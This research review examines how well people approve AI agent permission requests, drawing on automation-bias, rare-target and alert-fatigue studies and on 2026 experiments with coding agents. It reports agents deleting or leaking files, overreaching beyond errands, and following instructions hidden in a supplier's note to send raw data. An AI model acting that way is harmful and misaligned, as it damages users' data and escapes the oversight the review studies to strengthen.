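Anyone who builds a stand-in from recorded decisions has the same problem of interpretation. Suppose 100 people receive a permission request. Seventeen read it, and 35% of those refuse. Everyone else clicks "allow". The log will contain about 94 approvals, but only 11 of them will come from people who considered the request. More generally, if *r* is the share who read it and *d* is the share of readers who refuse, then

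$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - rd, \qquad \text{considered share of approvals} = \frac{r(1-d)}{1-rd}$$

This is only an illustration, because the inputs come from two different Android studies. If a better prompt doubled the number of readers to 34, the approval rate would fall from 94% to 88%, even though nobody's preferences had changed. A stand-in trained on the first log would be too lenient for the new prompt, and nobody could tell this from the click log.

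A recorded approval therefore reflects the interface and the person's situation at that moment, as well as their preference. To separate these influences, a developer needs to record what the person saw, including the wording, the default and the number of clicks needed to refuse. The developer should also record what the person was doing, how many requests had come before, and whether a denial would have had any downside for them. Dismissed prompts and answers reused through "always allow" need their own labels, because nobody made a fresh decision in those cases.

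It also helps to show people some of their past decisions and ask whether they still agree, as Nouwens and colleagues did. The second answers may be closer to what people want, but they are still imperfect, because people reviewing old decisions are no longer in a hurry and have less to lose by saying no. A developer who needs labels for what an agent should be allowed to do may prefer the second answers, but simulating the approver an agent will meet requires the original clicks and a record of the interface people were using.

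## When do people defer to a machine or miss a rare danger?

Someone who reads a clear prompt and wants to answer it properly can still allow a dangerous action. They may trust the machine that sent the request, they may have seen so few dangerous requests that they no longer look for them, or the request may arrive among many that don't matter. Psychologists have studied these lapses for decades in cockpits, airport security and hospitals, where people also check long runs of cases that are nearly all fine. The lapses have different causes and get worse under different conditions, so they can't all be explained as fatigue.

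### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. Suppose an agent describes the deletion of a colleague's branches as routine cleanup. An approver who believes this and clicks "allow" makes an error of commission. If the product marks risky commands in red but shows this one in black, an approver who allows it for that reason makes an error of omission.

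Complacency is a related lapse, in which people stop checking a machine because they believe it is reliable. Researchers usually treated it separately from automation bias until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed a single model of both, based on attention, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A programmer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another is in that position. Operators also tend to underestimate the possibility of a failure when a system fails only once in ten million hours, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

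In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem credible, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

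| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were good, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestions were bad. The inexperienced group was the most inclined to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger. Its 11 members had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

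The gap between scores with right and wrong suggestions combines the help from the right ones with the harm from the wrong ones, so it doesn't measure how much the wrong suggestions lowered people's scores compared with working alone. The system was also a poor one, wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But the radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, whereas the user of a coding agent may have seen hundreds of sensible requests before the first bad one.

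Experience protected people better in some other studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. The false markings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%, though each of these figures is based on only 30 readings. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents at two stages of training. Misleading estimates nearly halved the junior residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while the advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same.

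Some published evidence for automation bias may reflect participants who had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that several studies finding the bias recruited online workers, who earn more by working fast, and gave them unfamiliar problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies in which professionals did realistic tasks found much weaker evidence or none. These conditions can't fully explain the bias, because Dratsch and colleagues found a very large effect among professionals doing a familiar task.

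### A trial of faulty advice from ChatGPT

A wrong answer could be harder to reject when a language model explains it fluently and confidently than when it appears as a bare number on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested how faulty advice from a language model affects doctors. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically.

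Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group anyone belonged to scored the reasoning.

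| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

The averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If those cases were unaffected, the loss on each faulty case was about twice the overall figure, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

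Every group in the trial received advice, so it doesn't show that faulty advice was worse than none. An earlier simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals did make that comparison, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what people achieved without AI. Neither study compared a language model with a less articulate machine, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent text worsens automation bias.

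Unlike a model that a doctor asks for help, an agent asks the approver for permission to carry out its own plan, which might make people more suspicious. But the agent has usually read the files and the approver hasn't, so the approver often has to rely on the agent's account.

### When danger is rare

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss a target more often just because it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Participants searching images missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

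Professionals also miss rare dangers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe put the same breast cancers into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and into a test set with many cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test. People may also try harder when they know they are taking a test, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

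Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. This suggests that they demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and that they give up sooner when they haven't found one.

Demanding stronger evidence can be quite reasonable. Write *p* for the dangerous share of requests, *C*<sub>F</sub> for the cost of a false denial and *C*<sub>M</sub> for the cost of missing a danger. An approver who wants to keep the total cost down should deny a request only when

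$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 when half of the requests are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. An approver who should deny a suspicious-looking command in the first case should approve the same command in the second. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false denial, the threshold at 1% drops back to 1, and the approver should be as wary as when half of the requests are dangerous. Missed cancers and wiped servers do serious harm, so people's usual adjustment to rare danger may go too far. Giving up early is harder to defend because it leaves people with less evidence to weigh.

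People also miss rare targets when their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and tracked how often the participants' minds wandered. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

The effect is much stronger at the low rates that matter for agents. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden objects appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time. When an object appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases.

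*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* describes the relationship as logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold drop in frequency raises the miss rate by about the same number of percentage points. A logarithmic line through the two results from Wolfe and colleagues rises 13.5 points for each tenfold drop. At a frequency of 0.15%, that line predicts a miss rate of 41%, but players in the game missed 73% of targets. The relationship may be logarithmic in both tasks, but its steepness clearly differs between them.

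The players responded to how often each object appeared, not just to how often they found anything. An approver could have the same problem. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. Most of the dangerous ones delete files, and only one request in 10,000 sends private data to a stranger. The approver may stay reasonably alert to deletions and still miss the data leak.

Older research on vigilance, in which people watch for brief signals over long periods, found that they detect fewer signals as time passes. This decline is separate from the effect of rarity. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that in vigilance experiments the signal disappears if nobody catches it, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission request also stays on the screen, so the screening experiments are the closer match. Vigilance research applies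 better to someone who watches an agent work and has to interrupt it when something goes wrong.

### What doctors do with too many alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may interact badly with another drug or trigger an allergy. Overriding the alert means going ahead with the prescription, so it corresponds to allowing an agent's action. A 2006 review found override rates between 49% and 96%. Alert fatigue is a common explanation, and because overrides are frequently justified, a high rate could also mean that the software raises too many pointless alarms.

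In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two possible explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which people have too much to process and can't pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, which is close to habituation. The researchers examined records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The clinicians had received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations.

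Sheer workload made no difference. Clinicians with more visits than the median accepted 21.8% of reminders, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. The number of reminders per visit did matter. For each extra reminder per visit, a clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms. It was also 10% lower for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Put as a formula, with *k* extra reminders per visit and *r* extra percentage points of repeats, the model predicts

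$$\text{acceptance rate} = \text{baseline} \times 0.70^{\,k} \times 0.90^{\,r/5}$$

Two extra reminders per visit would roughly halve acceptance. However, the analysis compares different clinicians, so it can't show that a given doctor would accept a larger share of reminders if there were fewer of them. Clinicians who got more reminders may have had sicker patients, and the researchers could adjust for that only roughly.

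The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little to analyse. Once they had overridden an alert, they overrode repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. This could be inattention, but a doctor who has already decided that a patient tolerates two drugs together has no reason to reconsider at every renewal. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians did, possibly because they had less training in pharmacology and so relied more on the software.

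Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders from their launch. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, probably because more of these patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

This seems to contradict the app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which people rejected fewer risky apps as the warnings piled up. I think the two results can be reconciled, because clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year may have been ignoring them before the new one was introduced. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this exposure could have hidden desensitisation, and six reminders are not many. They also cite a trial of a different kind of alert, which asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical study. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

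The evidence on alert volume is also mixed. The 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. When one hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, but removing alerts that everybody ignores lowers the rate even if pharmacists respond to the remaining alerts as before. Clinicians often complain about relevance and timing. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, they described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

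### Do the usual remedies work?

Training is the most common proposal, but physicians in the Pakistani trial could still be misled by a language model's errors after 20 hours of instruction in using such models and judging their output. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't rule out that it helped somewhat. The radiology studies suggest that years of practice in the task itself help more.

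*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. For the branch request, a list of the affected branches and their owners would be easier to check than a paragraph on why the cleanup is safe, which might simply persuade the approver.

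In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. The researchers didn't assign the support at random, and physicians who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, these physicians had looked at the evidence and were misled by it, so more time spent reading would not necessarily have prevented their errors.

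They had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's. Making people decide first is one of the better-supported remedies, and *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which it reduced over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before they saw AI advice. The advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

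The order of events may matter less for average accuracy. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), described in *AI Consilium* (2026), compared doctors who got the AI's opinion at the start with doctors who got it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. For an agent's user, deciding first would mean listing the deletable branches before the agent proposes any, and many people use agents to avoid that kind of effort.

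The direct evidence that accountability matters is weaker. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch recommended making users feel responsible for their decisions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability. The contrast between paid online workers and professionals is consistent with this, but those groups differ in knowledge as well as in what they have at stake.

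None of these remedies makes a danger less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done worked, and it also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattering known targets through the task, again with feedback, helped somewhat, and it helped most with targets that matched the planted ones. A company could plant fake dangerous requests among an agent's real ones, but fake deletion requests might do little to help its employees notice a data leak.

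### Four causes and the errors they predict

The table below shows how each cause, acting alone, should affect how often people miss dangers. The curves are predictions based on the experiments above and on research on warnings. Nobody has yet measured all four in people who approve agent actions.

| Driver | What makes it worse | Predicted curve of missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Many similar requests, especially ones that tell the approver nothing new | Rises with each repeat, partly recovers after a break, and rises more slowly if the requests look different |
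| Time on task | Long, unbroken monitoring | Rises with time on duty even if few requests arrive, and falls after rest |
| Rarity | Fewer dangerous requests, overall or of one kind | Stays high from the first request of the day to the last, and rises by a similar step each time the danger becomes ten times rarer |
| Trust in the source | A good track record, persuasive support, and claims that are hard to check | Jumps on the requests that the machine gets wrong, and builds as its record improves |

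A simulator with one "fatigue" setting typically lowers the chance of catching a danger with each request the approver answers. This approximates the effect of repetition reasonably well, but it would count someone who has watched a quiet agent for three hours as fresh, because they have answered few requests. It would also give the first request of the morning the highest catch rate, although an approver who hasn't seen a dangerous request in months could easily miss one then. And it would assign the same catch rate to a command with no explanation and to one with a convincing but false explanation.

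Rarity also tends to reduce false alarms on harmless requests, whereas trust in a machine that wrongly reports danger increases them, as the inexperienced radiologists showed. A single setting that makes the approver more lenient can't produce both effects.

The problem is clearest when the agent improves. Suppose a new version asks for permission 10 times a day instead of 40, and the dangerous share of its requests falls from 1% to 0.1%. With the rate of decline from the app-store experiment, the fatigue setting predicts that the catch rate at the end of the day will rise from 73% to 86%. The line through the results from Wolfe and colleagues predicts a loss of 13.5 points from rarity alone, which would cancel the gain. The two estimates come from different tasks, so their similar size is a coincidence, but the effects do work in opposite directions. Trust in a more reliable agent would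 lower the catch rate further. As the agent improved, the simulated approver would therefore catch a larger share of dangerous requests while the real one caught a smaller share, and no single value of the fatigue setting could correct that.

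## How well do people judge the requests of AI agents?

Most of the research on people who approve AI agents' actions dates from 2026. Company logs show that users allow nearly every request, but researchers can't tell from the logs how many of the allowed requests were dangerous. In several experiments where the researchers knew in advance which requests were bad, people caught from 14% to 76% of them. Much of that range probably comes from differences in what the prompts showed, how rare the bad requests were, what else people had to do and how many requests they had already answered.

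### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share of rejected prompts had more than halved. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved and made fewer bad requests.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to Anthropic, a much higher rate than for individual commands. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people approve commands out of habit. The rejections show that users don't approve everything. But someone may reject a safe plan because they'd rather solve the problem another way, whereas they have little reason to object to a command that runs the tests.

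Many users have also arranged to see fewer approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing an interpreter is almost as broad as allowing every command, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. At some point, 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

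Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings let Codex launch another copy of itself with approvals switched off.

People seem to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Part of the rise may be because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

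The 97% approval rate is even harder to interpret because it covers only requests that reached a person. Someone who has allowed all Python commands may have let thousands of actions through without answering a prompt. The least patient users have switched the prompts off, so the rate mostly describes people who were still willing to be asked.

### What programmers say about their own care

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

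They also said their care depends on the request. About three quarters (76.6%) look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request surprises them. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. Deadlines had a similar effect. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

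Focusing on the riskiest requests makes sense if people can recognise them. A command that deletes a folder looks risky, but people may not look closely at a script with an ordinary name that does the same damage. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected.

These are self-reports from volunteers. The researchers found many of them through professional contacts and online forums, so people with strong views about agents may be over-represented. People can also be poor judges of how well they have checked an agent's work, although self-reports can be accurate. In the 2012 Android study, about as many people said they looked at permissions as the researchers saw doing so.

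In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the study had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

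The 39% success rate comes from reviewing finished code, which is a different task from answering a permission request, so it doesn't measure how often approvers catch bad requests. It is still a reason to treat the survey with caution, because people who honestly report reading requests carefully may miss important problems. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that skilled Python programmers were better at fixing the errors, but frequent users of agents were not.

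### What happens when review fails

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

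Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt told the user too little to judge the action. A few reports involved both problems.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of an uninformative approval prompt from Codex. A user asked the agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched the file for both words. The edit was what the user wanted, but a reader had to find it in the surrounding code. The prompt also offered to stop asking about edits of that kind. Short commands can be just as opaque. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means agreeing to run whatever the file contains.

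Mistakes of this kind can do lasting damage. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of it. One user turned off delete protection so an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The collection helps show how human review fails, but it can't show how often, because people rarely post about dangerous requests that they denied in time. Reports of switched-off prompts outnumber reports of bad prompts by more than two to one, so in many failures of human review, no one made a decision about the harmful action.

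Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Deleting rows from a live database would count as serious harm. The rate among all sessions must be much lower, since these had already been flagged. Some of the actions may also have run under an allow-rule without anyone seeing a prompt.

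### One dangerous command for 1,053 testers

In Anthropic's largest experiment, each participant judged one dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment the researchers had prepared. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command could do no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

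Only 143 of the testers denied the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. With this many testers, the human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The human catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline looks like approval fatigue, but the evidence for fatigue is weaker than for the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study couldn't measure whether any individual became worse at catching them. The figures instead compare testers who saw the command early with others who saw it late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned session length or when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been people who rushed from the start.

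Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers denied harmless prompts. Ordinary users deny at most about 3% of them. If the testers also denied about 3%, their 13.6% catch rate means that some of them noticed the danger. But if they denied 12.5% of harmless prompts, they could hardly tell harmless prompts from dangerous ones.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving. Earlier research on browser warnings found that such conditions can make people careless, although knowing they are being evaluated can also make them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in a blog post the next day that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. He still wanted more independent confirmation of the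 company's claims, mainly those about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

An average is also a poor guide to the most careful users' judgment. In March, Anthropic had written that its automated reviewer was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand. The experiment suggests that such people are uncommon among paid testers, but it does not show how well they judge requests.

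### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People without technical training did much better in a study of everyday errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 adults in the United States, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, each described on screen in plain language. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Yan registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

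The study compared three ways of handling permission. Some participants decided on every action. Others decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged as doubtful, which included all seven cases of overreach. The rest wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask.

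| | Decided every action | Decided doubtful actions | Wrote standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who decided every action denied 5.9% of the required ones, so they were telling required actions from overreach rather than refusing at random. Nearly all of them approved a phone call to confirm the flight, which Yan counted as overreach, and this lowered the share of overreaching actions they blocked. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

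Showing people fewer prompts didn't make them stricter. Participants who saw only the doubtful actions blocked slightly less overreach than those who saw everything, though the difference could be due to chance. The first group had good reason to be more suspicious, because Yan had told them the assistant would ask when it was unsure, and seven of their ten prompts were overreach. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with 8, but perhaps only because they didn't have to answer easy ones, such as a request to look up the travel time to the airport.

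Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules (81%), so most of the decisions came back to them later. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically because a participant had chosen "allow".

The approval rate of 67% on those 199 actions overstates how lenient rule-writers were, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. Even counting the automatically blocked actions, the assistant carried out 60% of all overreach in this group, compared with 40% among people who decided every action. Yan's adjusted estimate of the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32. More than half of the rule-writers were recruited later, for that group alone, which weakens the random assignment. But the gap was 25 points in the original sample, so the later recruits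 didn't create it.

Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved so much. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. "Ask" may also have seemed cautious and noncommittal, although it doesn't protect someone who later says yes. For example, none of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked every request for it without interfering with the tasks. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

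It's debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes. A user who is offered $12 travel insurance and decides it's good value has authorised it, even if the original task didn't mention insurance. Yan's catch rate measures whether people keep an agent to its task, but permission requests have other purposes too. Still, some approvals contradicted what the same people had said minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, participants had judged examples much like the overreach that followed. The rule-writers later received 56 requests of a kind they had said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24.

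Participants risked no real money or data, and they spent only about two minutes of a roughly 11-minute session on permission decisions. They reported feeling in control under all three systems, including the one that blocked the least.

### What the prompt shows

Sometimes a careful person can't catch a bad request because the approval prompt doesn't contain the evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

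Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The plainest showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence into one sentence. In the auditor example, that sentence stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, but not whether this broke the user's instructions.

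| Interface | Catch rate | False-denial rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate was 31 points higher with the fullest interface than with the plainest, while the false-denial rate was only 6 points higher. If the extra information had merely made people more suspicious, they would have denied many more harmless requests. People also understood the requests better, and their score on comprehension questions rose from 57% to 82%.

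Most of the gain came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for malicious requests was 8 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the log, but the interval runs from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either interface.

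A better prompt also has drawbacks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. At the rates in the table, someone with the fullest interface would stop about three more dangerous actions than someone with the plainest one, but would also deny 58 more harmless actions and spend nearly five more hours reading. Real users would probably deny fewer of both kinds, since people grow less suspicious when danger is rare. Even so, the extra reading and mistaken denials might lead someone to prefer the short prompt or switch it off altogether.

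The consequence statement also has to be correct. The volunteers saw correct statements, but software that misses a violation would show a reassuring one, and people might trust it as radiologists trusted wrong suggestions. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test deliberately wrong statements.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

The table below puts these results beside the earlier experiment with risky app permissions, in which students had learned which four permissions to refuse.

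| Study | What people judged | Share of bad requests | Other work | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One per session | Programming | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest prompt | Short descriptions | 50% | None | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action decided | Plain-language descriptions | 39% | None | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | Instructions, history and consequence | 50% | None | 75.8% |
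| App-store experiment | App permissions | 37% | Choosing and ranking apps | 87%, falling to 64% |

Wording is the best-supported explanation for part of the spread, because Hossain and colleagues changed the prompts but kept the kinds of request the same. It may also explain how people with no software background could do better than Anthropic's testers, whom the company's chart describes as developers. The effect of a request to "read your private messages" is clear from its wording, whereas an approver has to work out what a command would do. Anthropic considered its commands clearly dangerous, but that assumes the approver reads them.

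The rarity of bad requests probably matters a great deal too. Anthropic's testers had seen only ordinary prompts before the dangerous command appeared. Yan's participants met overreach in more than a third of the actions, after answering questions about whether an assistant should do such things. In the search experiments from the previous section, a tenfold drop in frequency raised the miss rate by about 13.5 points. At that rate, going from one bad request in two to one in 50 would lower the 45% catch rate with the plainest prompt by about 19 points, to about 26%, which is still well above Anthropic's result. This estimate is rough because finding an object in a picture is a different task from judging a request.

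Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence that alertness after a failure fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The result comes from only 18 people, and some tasks were much harder than others. Over the whole study, participants did no better on hidden errors after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, though, catching one dangerous request would do little to prepare an approver for another a month later.

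Having other work to do is a plausible cause, but none of these experiments tested it separately. Each prompt interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were writing programs, whereas the people in Yan's study and the volunteers who judged 12 requests had nothing to do but review. Pilots and other operators check machines less when they also have manual tasks, and the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said deadlines had the same effect on them.

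Session length explains less of the difference in catch rates than one might expect from the term "approval fatigue". The decline among Anthropic's testers is about as steep as the one in the app-store experiment. At that rate, a catch rate of 17% would fall to 5% after 50 prompts. The match is partly luck, because "early" and "50 or more" are loose categories. But the students began at 89% in the fitted model and the testers at about 17%, so most of the difference existed before people had seen many prompts. Studies with 12 or 18 requests are too short to show much decline, and they may overstate how well someone judges requests in the middle of a long day.

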